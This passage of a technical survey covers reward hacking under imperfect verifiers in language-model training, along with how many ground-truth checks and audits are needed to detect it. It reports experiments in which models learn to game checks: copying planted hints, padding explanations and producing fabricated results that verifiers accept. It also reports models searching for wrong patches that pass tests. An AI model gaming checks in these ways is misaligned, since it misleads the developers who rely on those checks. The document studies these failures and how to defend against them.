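3. If the records match up to some step, they also match at the next one. The training procedure chooses the prompt and samples the answer using only the record and the random choices. The verifier then returns the same verdict, because its verdicts don't depend on which rule is true, and the model receives the same update.
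4. The records therefore match throughout, and the monitor gives the same output in both runs. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false under rule 1. If it stays silent, it misses the errors under rule 2.

A monitor that uses randomness does no better. Its chance of raising an alarm is the same under both rules, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Longer training and more detailed logs don't help either, because step 3 applies to anything computed from the record. The argument also covers a finished reward model, whose scores during optimization don't depend on true quality.

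Knowing that accepted errors exist does not reveal which answers they are. Given any compatible rule under which the model produces both correct answers and accepted errors, we can make a second rule by swapping the labels of all accepted answers. Both rules include accepted errors and lead to the same record, so a monitor makes the same prediction about a given accepted answer under each, and that prediction is wrong under exactly one of them. If the monitor is randomized, its error probabilities under the two rules add up to one, so at least one is 50% or more.

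A training method that uses only the record cannot offer even the weaker guarantee of making accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. The method makes the same update under the original and swapped rules, and an update that lowers the probability of accepted errors under one rule lowers the probability of correct answers under the other.

KL penalties have the same limitation, because they depend only on the model and the reference policy. Moya and colleagues use the same inequality as Wahi to show that a small KL divergence bounds how much the probability of accepted errors can change. But the bound doesn't show whether that probability has risen or fallen, and if the reference policy already makes many accepted errors, staying close to it preserves them.

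### When accepted errors grow

Whether accepted errors become more common depends on how the model's parameters connect different kinds of answer. Let G be the correct answers, H the accepted errors and N the rejected answers. The model's acceptance rate is p, and q is the share of accepted answers that are errors. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest in proportion to its size. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate in very small steps, the log odds of an accepted answer being an error change at the rate

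p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The error share grows exactly when the bracket is positive. Moya and colleagues call its first term correctness-to-hack leakage. This term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. When it is negative, it pushes the error share down. The second term, hack bias, arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and if the gradients stay the same, it grows as errors become more common.

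The simplest case is a model with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. The bracket is then 2q − 1, so the error share grows only if errors already make up more than half of accepted answers. Even then, correct answers may become more common for a while. If the model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, the accepted error 50% and the rejected answer 40%, training makes both accepted answers more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the split is instead 10%, 80% and 10%, the rejected answer has little probability left to lose, and the correct answer becomes rarer.

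In real models, answers share parameters, so errors can start to spread when they make up a smaller share of accepted responses. Moya and colleagues simulated a small neural network choosing among fixed responses, with a verifier that initially accepted two thirds of them. When 10% of accepted responses were errors at the start, correctness rose throughout the run. At 50%, it fell throughout. At 30%, it rose and then fell, so the verifier had a validity threshold in the ordinary sense. The acceptance rate rose in all three cases.

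### An experiment with digit strings

Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on an artificial task. Each prompt contains six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a table that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. The correct answer is the resulting string of 12 digits, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also includes a hint with the correct last pair and at least one earlier mistake, so copying the hint always produces a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

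The model had already learned to copy the hint in the last stage of its preparation, when 30% of the demonstrations gave the correct answer, 30% copied the hint and 40% gave an answer that the verifier would reject. Moya and colleagues then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Judged by the verifier alone, the run was almost a complete success, with acceptance on test prompts rising from 69.5% to 99.4%, but correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

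Other runs also used audits, which are ground-truth checks of selected outputs. The method uses the audited errors to estimate which parameter changes make accepted errors more likely, then moves the parameters the other way, leaving out the part of this correction that would affect the rise in acceptance. When every accepted answer was audited, correctness reached 97.2%, with an average of 292.6 audits per run. When each accepted answer had a one-in-four chance of being audited, correctness reached 95.2%, with an average of 72.0 audits.

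The labels seem to matter more than the details of the correction. A simpler version that skips the removal step did slightly better by the end, with 98.4% correctness under full auditing and 96.1% under quarter auditing. The version with the removal step improved faster, reaching 85.0% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, versus 65.6% for the simpler one.

The experiment shows that the mechanism can occur in a language model trained with ordinary updates, but not how often it occurs in practice. The researchers planted the shortcut in every prompt, taught the model to use it, and used a short program to produce exact audit labels. Partial auditing probably worked so well because nearly all the errors came from one habit, so each label gave information about many other answers. A test suite with dozens of unrelated gaps would be harder to correct with so few checks.

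### What prior knowledge can add

The impossibility results concern guarantees that hold under every compatible correctness rule, including absurd ones. In the digit task, the swapped rule counts copied hints as correct and properly worked answers as wrong, which anyone who has read the prompt would reject. The record contains the full text of every prompt and answer, so a monitor that can apply the replacement table would find the errors immediately. Moya and colleagues say that knowing what a task requires can rule out the alternatives their proofs depend on. A monitor may also succeed on a particular task by luck or good design, but its success cannot be confirmed from the record alone.

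An earlier result has the same structure. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study an agent whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones. For any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, they construct its opposite, in which a reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, and pair it with a form of corruption that makes the observed rewards the same. A policy that does well in one case does badly in the other, so every policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible reward is at least half that of the worst policy.

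Everitt and colleagues get positive results by assuming that designers have made certain situations safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. A developer who relies on these assumptions is using ground truth that someone had to obtain earlier.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used such earlier ground truth to test four checkers for math answers without asking anyone to judge their verdicts. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that either preserve or change their mathematical meaning. A checker that rejects an equivalent form or accepts a changed one has certainly made an error. The test produced 307,420 verdicts.

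One checker tolerates relative errors of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the true answer was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the true answer was 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16% on this test therefore reflects only the share of reference answers that were 10,000 or more. The checkers also rejected many correct answers, accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of those written in an equivalent form, so the assumption that every correct answer passes does not hold for real verifiers. The impossibility results still hold without this assumption, because dropping it only adds more possible correctness rules, but it becomes harder to guarantee that a correction based on audits will raise correctness.

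Sometimes the necessary knowledge is easy to get. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from examples. Training with a verifier that checked answers only on the given examples led models to take shortcuts. When the verifier also required the answer to hold in logically equivalent versions of the task, the shortcuts disappeared. The developers didn't need to label more answers, but they had to know which changes to a task should leave its solution intact. It is much less clear what those changes would be for an open-ended task such as writing a research proposal.

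### Checking a verifier before training

Developers can also check the verifier against ground truth before training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for MBPP, a set of short programming problems with about three tests each. A related project provides about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

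This share predicted well where training would reward accepted errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems. On problems the check had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. But the errors did little measurable harm. After 400 steps, a model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new problems than one trained on the extra tests, and the upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points.

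Accepted errors did not become more common during Zhang's training runs, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. In Moya and colleagues' formula, hack bias and leakage must have been small or have roughly cancelled each other out. Zhang tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

The extra tests were an imperfect reference too. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed them. Zhang classified all of these programs using rules that a human adjudicator had approved, and only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

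In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4 searched for wrong patches that would pass the tests and found them for 22.4% of the tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 28.5% for Sonnet 4, which other papers still cite.) A low rate may therefore mean only that the search was weak, and a model that becomes more capable during training may find errors that the earlier check missed.

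Rajan could tell which patches were wrong only by comparing their behaviour with the benchmark's reference fix. Without this comparison, the first rate would have been 28.6%. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "wrong" patches turned out to be that fix. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also relies on a better reference. It pairs faulty verifiers with stricter versions to find errors in checks of math answers, structured data and code.

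#### A test with an exact reference

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) removes doubts about the reference by using a task whose true score can be computed exactly. A software policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain the decision by citing the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every smallest set of features that settles a decision. The true score rewards the model for citing the relevant features and no others.

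They built seven flawed verifiers and measured each one's selection error before training. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations whose true scores differ, with ties in the verifier's scores counting as half. A coin flip has a selection error of 0.5. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

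| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| AI judge extracts the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |
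| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Merges similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Verifiers that mostly ranked explanations correctly did little harm, even when their scores were far too low. Among the others, however, a higher selection error did not always mean more harm. The verifier that checked only the decision had by far the highest selection error, but it did less harm than several others because it soon gave every answer full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the sampled answers had the same score, so the model learned nothing from those steps.

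The most damaging verifier checked whether the cited features settled the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. In the first run, the verifier's average score reached 0.940 on new policies while the true score fell to 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues used three measurements to predict what kind of failure would occur: selection error, whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average, and how often all scores tied in a short pilot run. Verifiers that scored too high did more damage for a given selection error, because they rewarded bad behaviour that the model could learn. The AI judge scored the model's first answers too generously, at 0.884 against a true 0.731, so the researchers informally expected trouble. But the check on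 controlled explanations showed low selection error and scores slightly too low on average, and the run did as well as training on the exact score.

The size of the damage was much harder to predict. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

damage ≈ β · (selection error) · (share of steps with a learning signal)

with β = 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. They fitted it after the training runs. When they repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, the constants were 0.565 and 0.175, so the original formula would have overstated the damage by a factor of three or four. The verifier that encouraged padding cost 0.218 points of true score in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten replications. Differences in adapter size and numerical precision did not explain the gap. The check also depends on an exact true score,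 which few tasks have.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, offer a reason damage is hard to predict. They trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", models added it to working that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off below its normal peak. When it was "python", they wrote code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

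A lower error rate did not guarantee a better outcome. A verifier that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the true one made training plateau. A verifier that accepted them on only one side made strictly fewer errors but led to worse training, because it pushed the model steadily in one direction. The effect of a trigger word depended mainly on how common the associated behaviour was at the start and whether answers with that behaviour were better or worse than average. Measuring the second factor requires the true verifier.

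Egashira and colleagues also used the true verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten repaired most of the damage in the runs that had plateaued. In the runs that collapsed, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the true verifier at every second step.

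## How many ground-truth checks it takes

Egashira and colleagues could run their true verifier using almost no resources. On other tasks, a check may require an expert, a laboratory or a full training run, so developers may be able to run only a limited number. How much they can learn from those checks depends mainly on which question they want to answer.

### The cost of locating a peak

The illustrative curve for KL budgets, d(0.6 − 0.1d), peaks at d = 3. Stopping ε before or after the peak loses 0.1ε² of true quality. To detect this loss, a developer could check outputs from two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one at the peak and one ε away from it, and compare the averages.

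Suppose true scores have a variance of 1. The developer accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The standard formula for comparing two averages gives

checks per checkpoint = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.1ε²)² = 1,568 / ε⁴

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The fourth power appears because the loss near a smooth peak grows with the square of the distance, while the number of checks grows with the inverse square of the loss. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many checks.

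| Distance from the peak, ε | KL after overshooting by ε (nats) | Quality lost | Share of the peak gain | Checks per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.4 | 44% | 98 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.1 | 11% | 1,568 |
| 0.5 | 12.25 | 0.025 | 3% | 25,088 |

Large overshoots take few checks to detect. With 196 checks in total, a developer will probably notice when optimization has destroyed almost half the gain. Recovering the last 3% would take more than 50,000 checks and is rarely worth it. If quality falls more steeply past the peak than this curve does, missing the peak loses more quality, but the fall is also easier to see.

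Developers need fewer checks if they give both checkpoints the same prompts and compare the scores prompt by prompt. This pairing cancels out the variation that comes from some prompts being hard for any model. If the two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of c across prompts, pairing reduces the number of checks by the fraction c. The 1,568 checks at ε = 1 become 784 if c is 0.5 and 314 if c is 0.8. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that pairing is not guaranteed to help, because its value depends on how the scores vary together. It generally did help in the paper's tests on data from WMT, an annual machine translation competition.

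With best-of-n, the developer can reduce the number of checks further by taking the smaller sample from within the larger one. Best-of-50 and best-of-100 then give the same output half the time, and those prompts need no checks because the difference between them is zero.

The 1/ε⁴ rule applies to direct comparisons near the peak. A developer who assumes the curve is a parabola can use far fewer checks by measuring at widely spaced points. With 200 checks at each of d = 1, 3 and 5, a parabola through the three averages locates the peak to within about 0.3 in 95% of cases. Detecting the loss 0.3 from the peak by direct comparison would take about 194,000 checks per checkpoint. The error in the fitted peak shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, so the number needed grows as 1/ε². However, the developer has to deliberately push the model to 25 nats (d = 5), and if the true curve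 is not a parabola, the estimate will be off however many checks they make.

### Why accuracy on ordinary outputs is not enough

These calculations assume that developers check outputs from the optimized model. Checks on ordinary outputs are much less informative. Ma and Zhao (2026) show this for surrogates in design in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* A surrogate is a machine-learning model that predicts the result of an expensive experiment, simulation or training run. Researchers use it to score many candidate materials, molecules or network designs and pick the highest scorer. This is best-of-N with the surrogate as the proxy, where N is the number of candidates.

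A surrogate can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still lead a search to the worst possible choice. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and the other half are worth nothing. The surrogate scores all of them correctly except one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. Its R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a model accounts for, is 0.9995, but a search over all the candidates picks that worthless one. R² can also be far below zero when the surrogate ranks the candidates perfectly.

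The winner's score also becomes more inflated as N grows. Ma and Zhao prove that if the errors average zero and have light tails with scale σ, the expected over-prediction for the best of N is at most 2σ√(ln N). They also show that it grows in proportion to √(ln N) when the errors are normal and the candidates are equally good. In that case, the winner is over-rated by about 2.5σ on average among 100 candidates and by about 3.9σ among 10,000.

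### Checking only the selected outputs

A candidate is over-rated if its score exceeds its true value by more than some tolerance. If a share p of candidates is over-rated, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. In the worst case, the surrogate gives over-rated candidates the top scores, so one is selected whenever the pool contains any.

Suppose a developer draws pools of N = 100 and wants the winner to be over-rated at most ρ = 5% of the time. The developer also accepts a δ = 5% chance that the audit approves a surrogate that fails this standard.

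- **Random candidates.** The audit has to establish that p is at most ρ/N, or 0.05%. If it finds no over-rated candidates, this takes about (N/ρ) · ln(1/δ), or 5,990 checks.
- **Winners only.** In each round, the developer draws 100 candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and checks that one. The audit now measures the 5% rate directly. If it finds no over-rated winners, about (1/ρ) · ln(1/δ) checks are enough. The exact number is 59.

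Auditing the winners with a test that allows for one failure takes 93 checks. The surrogate still has to score thousands of candidates, but this takes little compute.

Random audits can also reject a surrogate that is safe. Ma and Zhao tested one that over-rated 4.8% of candidates, but none of its selections from pools of 100 were over-rated. To guarantee a failure rate of 1% by random checks, the developer would have needed fewer than 0.01% of candidates to be over-rated.

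Another test compared two linear models of the same kind, fitted on the same task. In random audits, the first over-rated 24.7% of candidates and the second 25.2%. With pools of 1,000, the first never chose an over-rated candidate and the second always did, because only the second had its errors at the top of its ranking.

### Two guarantees with very different prices

The 59 checks support a guarantee that the selected candidate is rarely over-rated, but they provide no evidence about whether the search missed a much better one. If the surrogate gives excellent candidates low scores, the search will miss them even if every winner is exactly as good as predicted.

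Ma and Zhao prove that any audit of this second kind of failure needs on the order of N/ρ checks, however the auditor chooses them. The argument below uses the same N, ρ and δ.

1. Let the surrogate place half of all candidates at the bottom of its ranking, and divide that half into 500 groups. Each group makes up 0.1% of all candidates.
2. In the safe case, every candidate is worth the same, so the surrogate cannot miss anything. In each of 500 unsafe cases, one group is valuable and everything else is worthless.
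3. In an unsafe case, a pool of 100 contains a valuable candidate about 9.5% of the time, and the surrogate almost always passes it over. This exceeds the 5% limit.
4. The surrogate's scores are the same in all 501 cases. A check can tell an unsafe case from the safe one only if it lands in the valuable group.
5. Suppose an auditor approves the safe case at least half the time and each unsafe case at most 5% of the time. When auditing the safe case, they must have at least a 45% chance of checking any given group. Over 500 groups, this comes to at least 225 checks on average.

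Ma and Zhao's best audit needs far more than 225 checks. In each round, the surrogate picks a winner from one pool, and the auditor checks this winner and one new candidate, then records whether the new candidate is better by more than a chosen margin. The failure rate is at most N times the rate at which this happens, so the developer needs about 5,990 rounds in which it never happens, or about 12,000 checks. Ma and Zhao call the audit optimal up to a logarithmic factor, but in this example it uses about 50 times as many checks as the lower bound.

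The audit may also reject a perfect surrogate. A new candidate has a 1% chance of being the best of 100 by luck, but the audit allows a rate of only 0.05%, so a perfect surrogate passes only if the margin excludes nearly all of these cases. Ma and Zhao point out this problem and note that an auditor could count only new candidates that the surrogate scored below the winner.

In simulations with pools of 100 and a failure limit of 10%, the guarantee against over-rated winners took about 250 checks, while the guarantee against missed candidates took at least 5,990. On a difficult problem, the smallest combination for the latter was 600 training labels and 6,742 checks.

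A developer deciding whether to trust a reward model's choices at n = 100 often needs only the guarantee that takes fewer checks. That guarantee covers only n = 100. At n = 1,000, rarer outputs would score highest, and they would need their own audit.

### Tests on problems with known answers

Ma and Zhao tested their audits on three problems where they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involved choosing settings for machine-learning models, with 1,152 and 576 combinations. The third was NAS-Bench-201, a public set of 15,625 small neural networks with recorded accuracies. They compared ways of predicting how much true value a search would lose by relying on a surrogate, using 432 fitted surrogates.

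The audit that compares winners with new candidates predicted these losses best. Its rank correlation with the losses was 0.89 to 0.99 with very many checks and 0.80 to 0.94 with 120 rounds. For R², the correlation was 0.59 to 0.80 on the first two problems but only 0.33 to 0.38 on NAS-Bench-201.

Savings were measured with another kind of audit, which certifies a minimum value for winners. The auditor checks 120 winners and takes the twelfth-lowest value as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later winners fall below it. This guarantee holds for any surrogate, but the floor is low when the surrogate is poor.

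On NAS-Bench-201, finding a network in the top 1% takes 100 checks on average when networks are chosen at random. When the surrogate first picked the best of 100, about a quarter of its picks were in the top 1%, so each success took about four checks. Ma and Zhao report this 25-fold reduction without counting the 200 labels used to train the surrogate or the 120 checks used for the audit. With these included, the reduction is 14-fold for a project that needs 100 good networks and 6-fold for one that needs 25. A project that needs fewer than about four would use fewer checks by choosing at random.

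The comparison with random checking overstates the surrogate's advantage, because better search methods that use only true evaluations would close part of the gap. The saving also applies only to finding some good candidate. To certify the best item on a fixed list, the developer must check every item at least once, unless the result for one item gives information about others.

Auditing winners can also show where to repair a surrogate. In simulations where a surrogate had lost approval because it made too many errors, correcting its predictions from the highest score downward restored approval after 50 to 530 corrections. Correcting randomly chosen predictions had not restored approval in any case after 6,400 corrections.

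### When an approval expires

An audit applies to one proxy and one source of candidates. Retraining the proxy may move its errors to the top of the ranking even if its average accuracy stays the same, as with the two linear models.

A change in the source of candidates has a similar effect. If a fraction β of the probability shifts to different candidates, the failure rate can rise from ρ to as much as ρ + Nβ. With pools of N = 100 candidates, a 1% shift makes this bound useless. The actual increase is usually smaller. In one of Ma and Zhao's tests, old approvals first exceeded their limit when about 20% of the probability had shifted. But developers usually don't know β, so they can't tell how much of the guarantee is left.

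Reinforcement learning changes the model at every step, so an audit of one model may not hold for the next. By the inequality that Wahi uses for KL penalties, a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats from the audited model could shift up to 1% of the probability. Best-of-n doesn't change the model, so an audit at a given n stays valid as long as the prompts and the proxy stay the same.

Renewing an approval takes as many ground-truth checks as granting it the first time. Ma and Zhao trained surrogates to predict accuracy on one image dataset, then used them to choose networks for two others. For all 24 approvals that they renewed with 120 new checks, 6% to 13% of winners fell below the new floors, which is within the 20% limit.

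The proxy's own predictions can't replace ground-truth checks, for the reasons given in the previous section. A procedure that counts repeated predictions as measurements can certify a worthless candidate without ever checking it against ground truth.

### Paying for repeated looks

Developers rarely fix the number of checks in advance. They look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. This invalidates ordinary tests, because each look is another opportunity for a significant result to appear by chance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps looking at an ordinary test for long enough is certain to reject a true hypothesis.

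Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks each and recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every task. The interval contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be valid at all times together, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

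Such methods work like a series of bets against the hypothesis the auditor hopes to reject. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money. If the hypothesis is true, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% error rate, the auditor can check the total as often as they like and reject the hypothesis when it reaches 20.

For example, suppose an auditor wants to reject the hypothesis that at least 5% of winners are over-rated, and guesses before starting that the true rate is 1%. They multiply the money by 0.99/0.95 after each good winner and by 0.01/0.05 after each over-rated one. The money reaches 20 after 73 checks if no winners are over-rated, and after 113 if one is. Audits with a fixed number of checks need 59 and 93, so being able to stop at any time requires about 20% more checks here.

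Severe failures take far fewer checks to find. If a system should answer 90% of questions correctly but gets only 50% right on some type of question, a well-chosen bet typically reaches 20 after about six checks. Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose which type of input to test next based on earlier results, and some of their audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass supports a general claim of reliability only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found any serious weakness.

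These guarantees assume the system stays the same during the audit. Ameur and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover updates to the agent under test. During training, each checkpoint therefore needs its own sequence of checks. To keep the total error rate at 5% over ten checkpoints, the auditor can allow 0.5% for each, which raises the target from 20 to 200. In the example, each checkpoint would then take 129 checks without a failure instead of 73, for a total of 1,290 across all ten.

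### Stretching the checks with a cheap judge

An AI judge can score thousands of outputs for the price of a few expert verdicts, but its average score may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of ground-truth checks to correct this bias:

estimate = average judge score on many outputs + average of (true score − judge score) on the checked outputs

If the developer chooses the checked outputs at random, the result is correct on average, however bad the judge is. A bad judge makes the result noisier, so developers usually give the judge's scores a weight that minimizes the noise. With the best weight and plenty of judge scores, the fraction of checks saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, so a correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the checks and 0.9 saves 81%.

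Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that when two checkpoints are compared, the relevant correlation is between score differences. The judge's scores have to reflect which checkpoint did better on a given prompt, and by how much. If this correlation is 0.5, the earlier example needs 588 paired checks instead of 784.

Optimization can drastically change the correlation between proxy and true quality. In the three-output example from the first section, the correlation is 0.88 on the reference policy's outputs, so using the proxy as the judge would save 77% of the checks. At n = 4, where true quality peaks, the correlation is 0.26 and the saving is 7%. At n = 20, the correlation is almost exactly −1, because nearly all selected outputs are A or C and the proxy ranks those two in the wrong order. The proxy then saves nearly all the checks, because a strong negative correlation predicts true quality as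 well as a strong positive one. A developer therefore has to measure the correlation again at each level of optimization pressure, using true scores.

#### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, no method of correcting a judge's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

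Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also 95% correct. In the best case, the judge flags all five wrong answers in every hundred, and its five errors are correct answers that it flags as wrong. Half of its flags are then false. The share of ground-truth labels the judge saves equals the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 47% here. If the model and the judge are both 80% accurate, the best possible saving is 37.5%.

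In experiments with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half, and only when the best models judged much weaker ones. The theorem does not depend on how capable the models are, so it still applies when a developer evaluates a new model that is at least as good as any available judge.

They also show that a judge can agree with the truth often and still give an unreliable average score. If a judge is right 84% of the time, its average score can be off by up to 16 percentage points in either direction, while leading models often differ by only a few points.

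#### When a judge makes certification harder

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study how to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit in *Noisy but Valid*. They use human labels to estimate how often the judge flags bad and good answers, then calculate how many flags to expect from a model exactly at the limit. A model passes if it gets fewer flags than this by a safe margin, which must allow for uncertainty about the judge.

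This margin can cancel the benefit of the judge. Suppose the limit is 5%, the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and the developer has 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. The judge would flag 14% of answers from a model at the limit, but under Feng and colleagues' formula, the margin lowers the highest passing flag rate to about 9%. The judge would flag nearly 11% of answers from a model that fails 1% of the time, so that model would usually not pass. An exact test using only the 100 human labels would certify the same model 74% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive how good a judge must be before their test beats human labels alone.

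### Choosing which outputs to check

Developers can also use fewer checks by concentrating them on outputs whose true score is hardest to predict. They still have to give every output some chance of being checked, and give more weight to results from outputs that were unlikely to be checked. Without this weighting, the average would mostly reflect the difficult cases.

The methods published in 2026 save a useful but limited number of labels:

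- Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine this approach with a confidence sequence. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they needed about 870 labels to reach an interval width of 0.10. The best competing method needed about 1,100, so the saving was about 21%.
- *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a smaller model to predict which test questions will be most informative about a larger one. Compared with choosing questions at random, it saves 15% to 28% of expert labels at the same accuracy. In the best case, 144 labels did the work of 200.
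- Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, choose a different approach and restrict the judge's estimated error rates to a plausible range. This accepts a small bias in return for less noise. It reduced squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

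An ordinary 95% interval with a width of 0.10 requires at most 385 random labels if the developer fixes the number in advance. The 870 labels used on Chatbot Arena suggest that being able to stop at any time can add more labels than adaptive checking saves.

Adding judges also takes more labels, because the developer has to learn how to combine their verdicts. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 verdict patterns, many of which will be rare or absent in a small labelled sample. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared simple ways of combining seven judges with a full table of verdict patterns. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and label budget, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

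Some methods use several judges and no ground truth. They infer each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges, which works if the judges' errors are independent once the true answer and the features of the task are known. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) makes this assumption more plausible by accounting for more features, but still recommends ground-truth labels where developers can get them. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of a label-free method rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as the judges' mistakes became more alike. With random human checks on 10% of cases, the average error stayed below 0.01.

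A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it evaluates. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents using websites, where three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of recordings but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In their own simulation with four agents, they corrected every agent's score using the same judge error rates. The corrected scores were off by up to 0.245 and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Randomly checking each agent's own work kept the bias below 0.003. Optimization can create the same problem between checkpoints if it makes outputs longer, so a developer who calibrates a judge on the reference policy may need new checks for every later checkpoint.

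## Early stopping

Early stopping limits optimization pressure by ending a training run once quality stops improving. The developer scores the model at intervals, ideally against ground truth, and then goes back to the best version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in their experiments. However, a KL budget must be chosen in advance, while early stopping finds the threshold by training past it, and the checks must be repeated for each new run.

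### The patience rule

The ordinary rule depends on a number k, called the patience.

1. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals and score it on held-out prompts.
2. Keep the checkpoint with the best score so far.
3. Count consecutive declines in the score, and return the count to zero whenever the score rises.
4. When the count reaches k, stop the run and use the best checkpoint.

If the scores are exact and quality has a single peak, the run ends between k − 1 and k + 1 intervals after the peak. The extra training wastes compute but does little harm to quality, because the developer goes back to a saved checkpoint. Evaluating more often shortens the extra training and leaves a saved checkpoint closer to the peak.

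Noisy scores cause false alarms. While quality is level, the chance that k + 1 successive scores are in descending order is 1/(k + 1)!, which is 50% for k = 1, 17% for k = 2 and 4% for k = 3. Another common version of the rule counts evaluations since the last record score. At the start of a level stretch, it stops the run after k further evaluations with probability 1/(k + 1), so it needs a larger k to avoid false alarms. But a lucky score resets this count only if it beats the record.

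Noise also hides real declines. If quality falls by 0.02 between two evaluations and each score has a standard error of 0.02, the second score is lower only 76% of the time. Evaluating twice as often doesn't help if the total number of checks stays the same. The fall between evaluations halves and the noise in each score grows by 41%, so the ratio of the fall to the noise drops to about a third of what it was.

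Picking the checkpoint with the best score also inflates that score, as it does for a surrogate's winning candidate. Among ten equally good checkpoints with a standard error of 0.02, the winner will look about 0.03 better than it is on average, so the developer needs fresh checks to measure its quality.

#### What patience, noise and spacing do in a simulation

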